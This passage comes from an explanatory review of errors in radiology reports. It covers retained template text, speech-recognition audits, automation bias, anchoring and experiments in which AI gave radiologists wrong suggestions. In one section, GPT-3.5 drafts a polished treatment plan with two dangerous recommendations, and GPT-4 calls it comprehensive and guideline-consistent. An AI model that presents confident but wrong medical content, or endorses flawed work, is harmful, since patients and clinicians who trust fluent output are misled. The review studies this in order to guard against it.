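| Reports with any error | 22 (27.5%) | 23 (28.8%) | 15 (18.8%) | 0 |

Headings alone helped less than one might expect. Full structure nearly eliminated mistakes in assigning and adding points, but 13 of 80 reports still had a wrong recommendation, compared with 17 for free text. Automatic scoring eliminated the wrong recommendations too, and reports took about 180 seconds on average, compared with 210 to 240 for the other templates.

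Zero errors in 80 reports is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4%, but the result is plausible because software can add reliably when it has the right inputs. The errors in the table seem to concern the scoring rather than the radiologist's reading of the image. If a radiologist calls an irregular edge smooth, the software will correctly add up the wrong points and insert a recommendation that fits them. The patient may then miss a biopsy even though the report contains no arithmetical error or contradiction.

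### Wrong sides and misheard words

Mix-ups of left and right are much rarer in signed reports than the retained template errors found in Cincinnati. Earlier studies cited in the Basel paper found left-right mix-ups in 0.048% to 0.055% of reports, or about one in 2,000. That is less than a hundredth of the rate at which Basel's proofreaders changed "left" or "right" in residents' drafts. Proofreading probably accounts for much of the gap. But some of the Basel changes reflect findings that a senior radiologist added or removed, and studies of finished reports miss any mix-up that nobody noticed.

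Speech recognition errors are far more common, though their rate depends heavily on what auditors count as an error. In the Mayo Clinic audit, 13 medical transcriptionists proofread 213,977 signed reports by 147 radiologists. They found errors in 9.7% of the reports and "material" errors in 1.9%, meaning they couldn't readily work out what the radiologist had intended. Reports on CT and other cross-sectional scans had higher error rates than X-ray reports, perhaps partly because they are longer.

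An Australian hospital group found much higher error rates in nearly 1,000 reports written in 2008. According to AuntMinnie's *Audit of radiology report errors stimulates change*, 36% of reports on CT, MRI, ultrasound and similar examinations contained errors, compared with 11% of X-ray reports. The auditors counted punctuation errors as well as wrong, added and missing words. At a large academic centre in the United States, only 31.6% of almost 18,000 reports were free of errors, according to AuntMinnie's conference report *Factors affecting error rate in speech recognition dictation*. The range of error rates, from 10% to nearly 70%, reflects differences in how strict the auditors were more than differences between the radiologists.

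Fewer than 2% of the reports in the Australian audit contained macros (stored blocks of text), so it shows roughly what happened when radiologists dictated nearly everything. A template prevents some speech recognition errors because the radiologist dictates fewer words, but it adds sentences that may be false for the patient. Whether a department gains overall depends on how serious each kind of error is, and none of these audits measured both kinds by their effect on patients. AHRQ PSNet's *Error rates in breast imaging reports* (2011) does separate out major errors, which were far more common in breast imaging reports from speech recognition than in those typed by transcriptionists.

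### Newer and larger audits

The studies discussed so far cover older software and, in Cincinnati, templates from around 2011. Researchers have since used language models to search much larger archives.

Pan, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *RadCLARE*, examined 571,264 finalised reports from a hospital in Wuhan, all from the year before it introduced error-checking software. The overall rate was 4.19%, nearly all of it spelling mistakes, which are a particular problem in Chinese because many characters sound alike. Other errors were rare:

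- A wrong or mismatched type of scan appeared in 0.18% of reports.
- Left and right were confused in 0.06%, close to the older estimates.
- The text didn't fit the patient's sex in 0.04%, and the same share didn't fit the patient's age.

Naming the wrong type of scan may be the closest error here to a template error, since using a CT template for an MRI report would cause it, but so would a typing slip. Mistakes about age and sex are rare. In Health Imaging's *Radiology Reports*, the radiologist Woojin Kim recalls that, judging from patients' calls, these mistakes seemed to upset patients most.

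The Wuhan rates need some caution because they appear to come from the software, without a manual check of every report. To test the software, experts annotated 1,000 reports from the same year and found 506 errors. Pan and colleagues describe these reports as randomly selected, but at a rate of 4.19%, a random sample of 1,000 should have contained only about 42 reports with errors. The software detected 437 of the 506 errors, so the sample most likely contained unusually many faulty reports. If it was random, the published rates are far too low.

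*Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in Kunming in which two senior radiologists read the text of 95,582 reports from March to May 2025. After resolving their differences, they agreed that 4,431 reports (4.6%) contained at least one error. Junior radiologists had drafted all the reports, and senior radiologists had routinely reviewed them. The error categories included contradictions between findings and impression, such as a "clear fracture line" followed by "no definite fracture". Either a leftover template sentence or a careless impression could cause such a contradiction, and the category doesn't distinguish between the two.

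American data give a lower figure for a narrower set of errors. *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025) looked for wrong negations, left-right confusions, wrong statements about change since an earlier scan, and transcription errors. Two models together flagged 606 of 55,339 reports from a New York hospital, according to *Fine-Tuned LLMs Improve Radiology Report Accuracy*. Two radiologists reviewed 200 of the flagged reports. Both confirmed the error in 99, and at least one did in 163.

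Those proportions, applied to all 606, suggest that between 0.5% and 0.9% of the hospital's reports contained a detectable error of this kind. The estimate is rough because the radiologists reviewed 50 reports for each type of error regardless of how common it was. It is also a minimum, because nobody counted the errors that the models missed. The gap between 99 and 163 also shows how often two radiologists disagree about whether a sentence is wrong.

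None of these newer audits counts retained template text separately, so the Cincinnati rates are still the only direct ones in these studies. No one knows whether they hold for today's templates, let alone for AI drafts.

### False sentences that fit the rest of the report

An auditor who reads only the text can find a false sentence if it conflicts with another sentence, the patient's recorded details or ordinary language. The forgotten adrenal line in the invented chest CT doesn't conflict with any of these, so the auditor would pass the report.

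The audio recording wouldn't help either. This radiologist said nothing about the adrenal glands, so the recording would show only that the line wasn't dictated, which is also true of most correct default sentences.

The same applies to another example in *The Proceedings of the 19th International Cancer Imaging Society Meeting*, "Uterus: No masses" in a report on a patient who has had a hysterectomy, unless the report also mentions the operation. The sentence would not count as a material error at the Mayo Clinic either, because a transcriptionist can understand it.

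Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They excluded abnormalities that were missing from the whole report and visible only on the images, and their reviewers could not see the images or patient records. Pan and colleagues also excluded diagnostic errors associated with images. False statements in signed reports could therefore be more common than the 4% or 5% found by such an audit.

Human readers also miss errors visible in the text. Wang and colleagues gave three radiologists 300 reports, each containing at least one error. The most experienced radiologist found and correctly classified 67% of the errors, and the least experienced 45%. Some of the remaining errors may have been found but misclassified, but an audit with a single reader would probably undercount even plain contradictions.

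Errors that can be detected only by checking the images may be the more harmful ones. Gormly, Brown and Agarwal, in *Proceedings of ICIS SGCR-WIRES 2024*, reviewed 134 cancer CT reports from an Australian database of known discrepancies. In 96% of the reports, the radiologist had missed something on the scan, and 80% of the errors were likely to have affected treatment. Radiologists had used a cancer template for 92 of the 134 reports, and the researchers found no significant link between template use and errors. But every report in this group had an error, so the share that used a template means little without the equivalent share for correct reports.

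To measure how often default text is false, researchers would have to draw a random sample of signed reports and check each default sentence against the images. They would also need the original template to tell default sentences from those the radiologist wrote. None of the audits described here did this.

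## Why do readers miss errors in text they did not write?

Readers probably miss these errors mainly because they check less closely when a source is nearly always right. Anchoring on a first answer, the rarity of errors, fluent wording and lack of time likely make this worse. Most of the evidence comes from students in simulated flights and from people searching images, so applying it to report text requires some inference.

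### Watching a machine that is usually right

In Skitka's flight simulation, students who had a monitoring aid often missed events that it failed to announce, even though they thought the aid was less reliable than it was. It announced 94% of events, and on average they estimated that it announced 81%.

Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 with errors of omission and 0.66 with errors of commission, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Students who thought the aid often gave wrong instructions made fewer errors. (This relation is reversed at one point in Skitka's commentary, but the correlations support the version given here.) These answers come from 39 students who filled in a questionnaire after the flights, so they can't show whether the attitude caused the errors.

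*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such experiments, attributes the failures to how people divide their attention. When people have several tasks at once, they take attention away from the one that a machine seems to be handling. Both experts and beginners do this, and simple practice does not prevent it. Radiologists similarly divide their attention between new images, old images, dictation and the telephone. If the explanation applies to them, they should miss more draft errors when they are busy and pay the least attention to sentences that have nearly always been true, such as the adrenal line in the invented chest CT.

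The closest medical parallel may be the electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, because many machines print a suggested diagnosis beside the tracing. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link et al., 2023) cites a study in which clinicians accepted a wrong computer diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, the mistake led to unnecessary drug treatment. We can't tell from these percentages how many of the same tracings the clinicians would have misread without the printed diagnosis.

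The 2010 review concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. A second experiment by Skitka, with 144 students, had a slightly more hopeful result. The automated aid gave six wrong instructions, and students with ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 of them. Students who were told about automation bias and how to avoid it followed 2.59. An order to verify every instruction made no clear difference (3.31), and neither did showing the word "Verify" on the screen or adding a second crew member. None of these measures helped students notice events the aid failed to announce.

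Training reduced errors of commission but did not eliminate them. A notice that asks radiologists to check the draft before signing resembles the "Verify" prompt, which had no effect.

### Anchoring on the first answer

An AI draft can give radiologists an answer before they have formed their own. People tend to stay close to the first answer or number they see, even when they try to judge for themselves, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. If a draft describes the heart as "mildly enlarged", a radiologist who would otherwise have called it normal may decide that it does look a little large.

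Anchoring on the draft should matter most for questions of degree, such as heart size or the change in a nodule, because radiologists can reasonably read the same images differently. It should matter less for yes-or-no questions, such as whether the gallbladder is missing. The effect should also be stronger for drafts generated from the images than for impressions drafted after the radiologist has dictated the findings.

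A draft might also change how much evidence the radiologist needs before reporting a finding. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes this possibility with software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. A doctor who would normally recall a patient because of a moderately suspicious area may wait to see whether the computer marks it, and not recall the patient if it doesn't. Similarly, if a draft report leaves out a faint shadow, the shadow might have to look more convincing before the radiologist adds it.

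There is little direct evidence that readers anchor on AI output. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) includes anchoring in a diagram of how clinicians rely on AI, but labels the diagram a conceptual framework and does not estimate the effect. Experiments that give radiologists wrong AI suggestions come closer to testing anchoring.

Sánchez also points out that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do. A junior radiologist who leaves "part-solid nodule" in a draft may not know how to tell a part-solid nodule from a solid one, in which case a warning about bias would do little good.

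### Errors that hardly ever occur

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants searched displays for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only one display in a hundred did.

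The effect also appears in the clinic. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers in ordinary work, where cancer is rare. North American screening involves only three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Readers in the session may also have tried harder if they realised it was a test.

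One explanation is that people stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, many of the misses happen because the person never looks at the target before answering "absent". Another explanation is that someone who has pressed "absent" a hundred times may press it again out of habit before thinking. A radiologist can similarly skim the lower half of a draft or click "sign" out of routine.

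If proofreading worked like Wolfe's experiment, better drafts would lead to worse checking. The table applies his miss rates to 1,000 imaginary drafts.

| Drafts with an error | Share of errors missed | Errors left in 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

Readers check less carefully from row to row, but the reports still improve because the model's errors decrease faster than readers' carelessness increases. This is somewhat reassuring for departments that want to use more accurate models, but less so for those that rely on radiologists to catch the model's errors.

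The numbers for text could be very different, because a target in a search display looks different from everything around it, whereas "Adrenal glands normal" looks the same whether it is true or false. Still, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists many kinds of search in which the low-prevalence effect occurs, including letters, road hazards, baggage scans and skin lesions, so it would be surprising if it did not also occur in proofreading. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as difficult to reduce.

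### Stopping after the first finding

A radiologist who has found one abnormality may stop looking for others, an error called satisfaction of search. A draft could encourage this even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose the draft report of a chest CT correctly states that a nodule has grown from 5 to 8 mm, which answers the referring doctor's question. The radiologist confirms the growth on the images and signs the report without noticing a small destructive rib lesion that the draft left out.

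Anchoring would pull the radiologist towards a false statement in the draft. Here the draft contains nothing false, so checking each sentence would not reveal the omission. If this explanation is right, radiologists should miss omissions most often when the draft contains a striking and correct finding.

Incomplete searches are common. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking research in which radiologists' eyes never rested on the area around the cancer in more than a third of missed cancers. That figure doesn't show why the radiologists stopped looking, and it concerns misses in general rather than misses with a draft on the screen. A draft might help in some cases by mentioning an organ that the radiologist would otherwise have skipped.

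### Prose that sounds competent

Schwartz and colleagues used GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to generate a treatment plan for a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain. The tidy, numbered plan contained two dangerous recommendations. The first was to start HIV drugs within two weeks of the antifungal treatment, although starting them early had increased deaths in a trial. The second was to use drugs to lower the pressure in the skull, where guidelines recommend draining fluid. The researchers then used GPT-4, a newer model, to assess the plan, and its output described the plan as comprehensive and consistent with guidelines.

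Schwartz and colleagues argue that non-experts easily overlook such errors because the style is fluent and authoritative. One reason for the style may be that many models are trained partly on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer confident answers. The models in this example are now old, and the researchers did not test whether readers caught more errors in a clumsier version of the plan. The example therefore shows that well-written text can be dangerously wrong, but not how much the writing contributes to missed errors.

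Readers may reasonably use style as a clue to accuracy. When a trainee writes a muddled report, the senior radiologist can often tell which part the trainee was unsure about. But a model can write just as smoothly about something it got wrong, as Lingshu did in the comparison by Lim and colleagues.

Readers can also miss errors in numbers. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* warns that errors in automated measurements look plausible. If the software measures a nodule from the wrong edge, the resulting "8 mm" looks no different from a correct measurement.

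Good prose may mislead referring doctors more than radiologists, because radiologists have the images and the expertise to spot errors, while referring doctors often have only the report. Researchers could test this by putting the same false statement into a polished draft and a clumsy one, then comparing how often each group catches it in each draft.

### The cost of checking

A radiologist can distrust a draft and still miss its errors because there is too little time to check it. Suppose a chest CT draft has 20 sentences and comparing each with the images takes 10 seconds. If one draft in 50 contains a serious error, the radiologist spends nearly three hours checking for each error found. The extra time is less than that because the radiologist has to look at most of the organs it describes anyway. But the example shows why someone with a long list of waiting scans might check only the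 sentences that seem most important.

Alberdi and colleagues object to the word "complacency" partly because it suggests that the user is at fault. They cite Wickens and Dixon, who argue that people knowingly depend on an imperfect aid to save their attention for other tasks. In their own work on mammograms, Alberdi and colleagues found that computer support had harmful effects even where users said they mistrusted it.

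Dealing with an aid's output also leaves the user less time for the images. If a mammogram has many false marks, the doctor has to consider each one and may dismiss a correct mark among them. Likewise, a radiologist who has just deleted five invented comparisons from a draft might have less attention left for a nodule that the draft omits. Training people to be more suspicious wouldn't help much with this problem, and could make it worse if it slowed them down further.

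### How autocompletion may change what radiologists write

A radiologist who is given a complete draft judges sentences that already exist. Autocompletion suggests words earlier, while the radiologist is still deciding what to say, so it may change the content of a report as well as how long it takes to write.

Suppose a radiologist types "small", intending to write "small rim of fluid on the left, less than last week", and the program suggests "small left pleural effusion". The suggestion is true, and accepting it takes one keystroke instead of typing ten more words. The radiologist accepts it, and the report omits that the fluid has decreased.

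A language model suggests likely next words, so it will tend to offer the usual description and leave out what is unusual about a patient. Over many reports, this would probably lead to more stock phrases, fewer comparisons and perhaps fewer expressions of doubt. Some of this could be an improvement, because referring doctors may find standard wording easier to understand.

Hawkins and colleagues compared the report with the audio recording. This method would not detect the lost comparison, because the radiologist never dictated it and deliberately accepted the shorter phrase. A better test would be to have radiologists report the same scans with and without suggestions, then compare which facts appear in the reports. Without such a test, the effect on content is a reasonable prediction from how the tool works, and its size is unknown.

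### When relying on the draft is reasonable

A radiologist who misses an error in a draft may have trusted the draft a reasonable amount. Alberdi and colleagues call trust that fits the evidence "normative reliance." If a computer marks nearly all cancers, an unmarked area is less likely to contain cancer, so a reader with limited time has good reason to search it less thoroughly. That reader will miss some cancers that the computer missed, but may still miss fewer overall than without the computer.

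Skitka's results can support opposite conclusions about the aid, depending on which events are counted. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which appears to report the same experiment, states in its abstract that participants without the aid outperformed those with it. This was true of the events on which the aid failed. The aided group did better overall because, on the 88 events the aid handled correctly, students with it gave about 83 correct responses and those without it about 72.

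The students were still biased when they followed the aid's wrong instructions, because they knew that the gauges were more reliable. Radiologists rarely have anything as reliable as those gauges. A radiologist may sensibly agree with a draft that calls a faint shadow a blood vessel, even if the shadow turns out to be a tumour. To show that the radiologist was biased, a researcher needs to know how accurate such drafts usually are and what the radiologist would have concluded without one.

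Relying too little on AI can also lead to errors. Sánchez cites a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written diagnostic cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The doctors would probably have scored higher if they had followed the model more often.

### How many draft errors can a radiologist miss?

A simple model shows when drafts reduce the total number of faulty reports. It uses four quantities:

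- *e* is the share of drafts with a significant error.
- *m* is the share of those errors that the radiologist misses.
- *b* is the radiologist's error rate when the draft is sound.
- *c* is the radiologist's error rate without a draft.

Drafts help when

*e* × *m* + (1 − *e*) × *b* < *c*

In an invented example, *e* is 10%, *b* is 2% and *c* is 4%. Without drafts, 1,000 reports contain 40 errors. With drafts, 900 of the 1,000 start from sound text, and the radiologist makes an error in 18 of them. The other 100 drafts are faulty. If the radiologist misses the errors in 22 of these, the total reaches 40, the same as without drafts, so the limit for *m* is 22%.

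The limit changes a great deal with small changes in the other values:

| Faulty drafts (*e*) | Errors on sound drafts (*b*) | Errors without drafts (*c*) | Limit for missed errors (*m*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 4% | 12% |
| 10% | 2% | 4% | 22% |
| 5% | 2% | 4% | 42% |
| 2% | 2% | 4% | No limit |
| 10% | 3% | 4% | 13% |
| 10% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

If only 2% of drafts are faulty, the radiologist could miss every error in them and the reports would still be better than before. In the last row, sound drafts don't prevent any of the radiologist's own mistakes, so nothing offsets the errors that faulty drafts introduce, and the radiologist must catch almost all of them to keep the reports from getting worse.

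Skitka's experiment fits the formula surprisingly well. The aid was wrong on 12 of 100 events, and students using it made errors on 53% of these. They made errors on 5.6% of the other events, while students without the aid made errors on 16.3% of all events. With these values, the aid reduces total errors as long as students make errors on fewer than about 95% of the events it gets wrong, so it helped here. Radiologists presumably make fewer errors unaided than these students did, so a draft can prevent fewer errors.

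The model leaves out several things that matter in a hospital, including differences in how much harm significant errors cause. If the radiologist in the first example misses 15% of the draft errors, the total falls from 40 to 33. But if each missed draft error does twice as much harm as an ordinary one, the harm is equivalent to 48 ordinary errors, so the drafts increase total harm. Alberdi and colleagues raise this problem for aids that fail on rare, serious cases. They also warn that an aid can reduce the risk for the average patient while increasing it for a particular age or ethnic group.

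The formula also treats *m* as fixed, whereas the prevalence experiments suggest that it rises as faulty drafts become rarer. A department also cannot estimate *m* from a radiologist's ordinary error rate. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) focus on whether the person and the machine fail on the same cases. If both tend to miss faint nodules, the radiologist will miss far more than 4% of the nodules that a draft omits, but would have missed many of them without the draft too. If the model fails on scans that the radiologist would have read correctly, every error the radiologist misses in the draft is one that would not have occurred without it.

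Finally, the model does not include time. A draft that saves two minutes per scan without changing the error rate might be worth using, especially if the radiologist spends those minutes on difficult images. If the department uses them for more scans, the radiologist may have less time to check each draft, and *m* is likely to rise.

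## What happens when AI gives radiologists a wrong suggestion?

Radiologists make considerably more errors when AI gives them a wrong suggestion than when they read the same images without AI. Experience protects them somewhat, though it seems to help more with false alarms than with abnormalities the AI missed. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which the AI produced a category, a label or a mark on an image, so it applies only indirectly to radiologists who edit drafted text.

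### A wrong category on a mammogram

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with what appeared to be a new AI system. According to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, the program suggested a category for each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, and could show a heatmap as a coloured overlay on the image. The radiologist then chose a category. The main categories run from 1 (normal) to 5 (very probably cancer), and the choice helps doctors decide whether a woman needs further tests.

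There was no real AI behind the suggestions. The first 10 were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the program, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists put in the correct category:

| Experience | Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
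| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With correct suggestions, the three groups performed almost equally well. With wrong ones, the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, chose the right category about twice as often as the others, but still only 45.5% of the time. That group had only five radiologists, so the figure represents about 27 of 60 readings.

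The table compares radiologists' accuracy after correct and wrong suggestions, but it doesn't show their accuracy without AI. If inexperienced radiologists would have got 60% right without help, for example, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. The full 60-point drop therefore probably overstates the harm from wrong advice.

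Sánchez lists further reasons not to apply these percentages to a clinic. The tool was simulated, it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. It's hard to know whether these differences raised or lowered the percentages. A radiologist may look harder when a real patient could be harmed, but may also check less carefully when errors are rare. The score also counts all wrong categories equally. Confusing category 1 with category 2 (a harmless finding) usually makes no difference to the woman, but confusing 3 with 4 can decide whether she has a biopsy.

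### Cancers that the AI did not mark

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) compared mammogram reading with and without a commercial AI product made by Lunit. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same 60 six weeks later with the AI's marks on the screen. Cameras tracked their eyes. The software marked every area it scored at 10 or more on a suspicion scale from 0 to 100.

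The researchers deliberately chose many cases where the software was wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 mammograms and marked healthy tissue in 14 normal ones. It was right on the other 32, of which 26 showed cancer and 6 were normal.

For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from 10 cancers to 5 or 6.

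Sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it, a difference of 32 percentage points, as AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* correctly states. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, instead writes that unassisted radiologists had a "32 percent higher" sensitivity, but the relative difference was about 82%. Hall's wording also suggests that some radiologists used AI and others didn't, when the same ten radiologists worked both with and without it.

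Readers judged normal mammograms more accurately with AI even when it had falsely marked them. On the 14 normal mammograms that the AI had marked, median specificity (the share of normal mammograms that readers correctly judged not to need follow-up) rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie shows one of these mammograms, on which the software had placed three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged something on it without AI, but only two did with AI, possibly because the low scores reassured them.

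The readers may have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms because they had become more reluctant to flag anything in the second round, whatever the AI marked. Everyone read without AI first, so the design can't fully separate the effect of the AI from that of a second reading. But according to the researchers' comments in Hall, the readers' eye movements changed only on cases where the AI was wrong, and a general reluctance should have affected the other cases too. A comparison group that read the mammograms twice without AI would help settle the question.

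The eye-tracking differences were small. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers' eyes paused 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. Over a 25-second reading, that is about 11 pauses instead of 12. Taib and colleagues suggest that readers missed cancers because they searched less, but so small a change seems unlikely to explain why sensitivity fell by nearly half, unless the lost pauses would have fallen on the cancers. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it. The average pause also shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds in one group of cases. Taib and colleagues report this for the cases with false marks and AuntMinnie reports it for the missed cancers, but a difference of 0.02 seconds hardly matters in either group.

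*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* gives some support to the idea that people trust a negative AI result too much. In this study, a second reader made the final decision after either a radiologist or AI had read the mammogram. Radiologists and AI were almost equally sensitive as first readers, at 84.3% and 83.6%. The second reader raised sensitivity to 90.7% after a radiologist but only to 85.2% after AI. Second readers may have been less willing to question the AI, or the cancers the AI missed may also have been harder for people to see.

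### Does it matter whether the AI result stays on record?

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) tested whether radiologists follow wrong advice more often when a record would show that they had disagreed with it. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT. Half the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the others, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of the image, supposedly from an AI program, and the experimenter read the result aloud.

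The researchers had chosen the AI results themselves. They labelled 4 of the cancers "Normal" and 8 of the healthy patients "Abnormal", and gave correct results for the other 78. In one session, they told the radiologists that nobody would save the AI results; in two others, they said the results would stay in the patient's file. In the last session, a box also outlined the suspicious area whenever the label was "Abnormal". Six radiologists took part, but the researchers excluded one who had partly seen through the cover story.

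These are the error rates on the 12 X-rays with wrong AI results:

| Session | Cancers without follow-up | Healthy patients sent for CT |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The wrong "Normal" label had a large effect. Radiologists who almost never overlooked these four cancers on their own left between a fifth and a third of them without follow-up when the label was wrong. The size of this effect is uncertain, because four cancers and five radiologists give only 20 readings per session and the percentages are estimates from a statistical model. The false-alarm rate was high even without AI, perhaps because the researchers had described all the patients as smokers aged 55 to 75, for whom ordering a CT is the cautious choice.

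Radiologists followed a wrong "Abnormal" result from the AI more often when they believed it would stay in the file (86.0% compared with 80.5%, p = 0.03). The difference for missed cancers was in the same direction but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that it feels legally safer to agree with an AI result that others can later find. Nobody could sue these radiologists, so the effect might be larger in practice. The same pressure could arise if a hospital stored the original AI draft beside the signed report.

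The share of cancers labelled "Normal" that radiologists missed fell from 33.0% to 20.7% in the session with boxes, although these cancers never had a box. Bernstein and colleagues think the boxes may have made other images easier to read, leaving radiologists more effort to put into the unmarked ones. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing each X-ray for the fourth time, so practice could also explain the improvement.

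The problem existed before current AI. Bernstein and colleagues cite a mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues on cancers that detection software had failed to mark. Readers without the software recognised 46% of these cancers, while a separate group using it recognised 21%.

### Advice labelled as human or AI

People might follow wrong AI suggestions because they overestimate machines, or because they tend to follow any competent-sounding advice. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) separated these explanations by changing only the stated source of the advice. They gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers attributed it to an AI system in half of the study conditions and to an experienced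 radiologist in the other half. Each participant received six accurate suggestions and two inaccurate ones.

The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, but the label did not significantly affect their diagnostic accuracy. Radiologists' accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower with inaccurate advice than with accurate advice, and the other doctors' was about 38 points lower. Like the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, this one had no unaided group.

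This result complicates the term "automation bias", because the same errors occurred when the adviser was supposedly human. It also means that a department can't judge how much its radiologists rely on AI by asking what they think of it. Encouragingly, doctors felt less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their correct ones, so a radiologist who feels slightly uneasy about a suggestion may have good reason to look again.

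Gaube and colleagues also emphasise differences between individuals. Among the radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received inaccurate advice, and another 28% were right both times. Two cases per person are too few to show that some radiologists are easily misled and others never are. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of being misled each time, about 25% would be wrong twice and 25% right twice, which is close to the actual result. The other doctors did worse, with 42% wrong both times and 17% right both times.

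### Which readers are most easily misled?

Less experienced readers seem more likely to follow a wrong suggestion, as the results of Dratsch and colleagues indicate. The clearest support concerns false alarms on brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the wall of an artery) with and without AI. When the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers gave this rating 18 times without AI and 14 times with it, and very experienced readers gave it 19 times in both conditions.

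The experienced screening readers in Taib and colleagues' study also coped well with false marks, but they missed many more of the cancers that the AI had missed. An expert can inspect the area under a false mark and recognise a harmless variation, but has no marked area to inspect when the AI misses a cancer. Experience may therefore help readers reject false marks more than it helps them notice missing ones, although the two studies differ too much to prove this.

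Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers, who take X-rays and, in the United Kingdom, sometimes report on them. Each participant received three examinations, chosen at random from 21 of the hand, arm or elbow. For each one, they gave an answer, saw a heatmap of the areas the AI had used, and then saw the AI's answer with its percentage confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. On one abnormal examination, it gave the wrong answer with 99.3% confidence.

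| Change in accuracy after all AI feedback | Students | Radiographers |
|---|---|---|
| AI correct | +13.0 points | +14.7 points |
| AI wrong | −9.6 points | −4.3 points |

The students lost about twice as much accuracy as the radiographers when the AI was wrong. They also reported changing their minds more often after seeing its verdict (32.7% compared with 19.3%). The loss of 9.6 points is much smaller than the drops in the mammography experiments, perhaps partly because participants had already committed to an answer. But the figures come from only 53 student decisions and 39 radiographer decisions after the AI's wrong verdicts, and the difference in accuracy between the groups was not statistically significant. Many participants also viewed the X-rays on mobile phones, which would make fractures harder to see.

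Even this poorly performing AI raised overall accuracy, from about 52% to 61%. One reason may be that participants had more trouble with the examinations that the AI got right, so it could help most where they were weakest. Before seeing any feedback, they scored 49% on those examinations and 62% on the ones that the AI got wrong.

The heatmap did not help participants recognise the AI's errors. On examinations with an abnormality, their accuracy fell from 63% to 59% after they saw the heatmap, and rose to 70% only after they saw the verdict. Sánchez argues that an explanation computed after a prediction may persuade doctors without helping them tell a correct prediction from a wrong one. The heatmap in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment evidently did not prevent radiologists from following wrong categories either, but the researchers did not compare it with a version without a heatmap.

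A much larger study found no simple link between experience and the effect of AI. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of each of 15 findings on a scale from 0 to 100, with and without AI. The researchers measured how far each estimate was from the reference answer and how much the AI reduced that distance.

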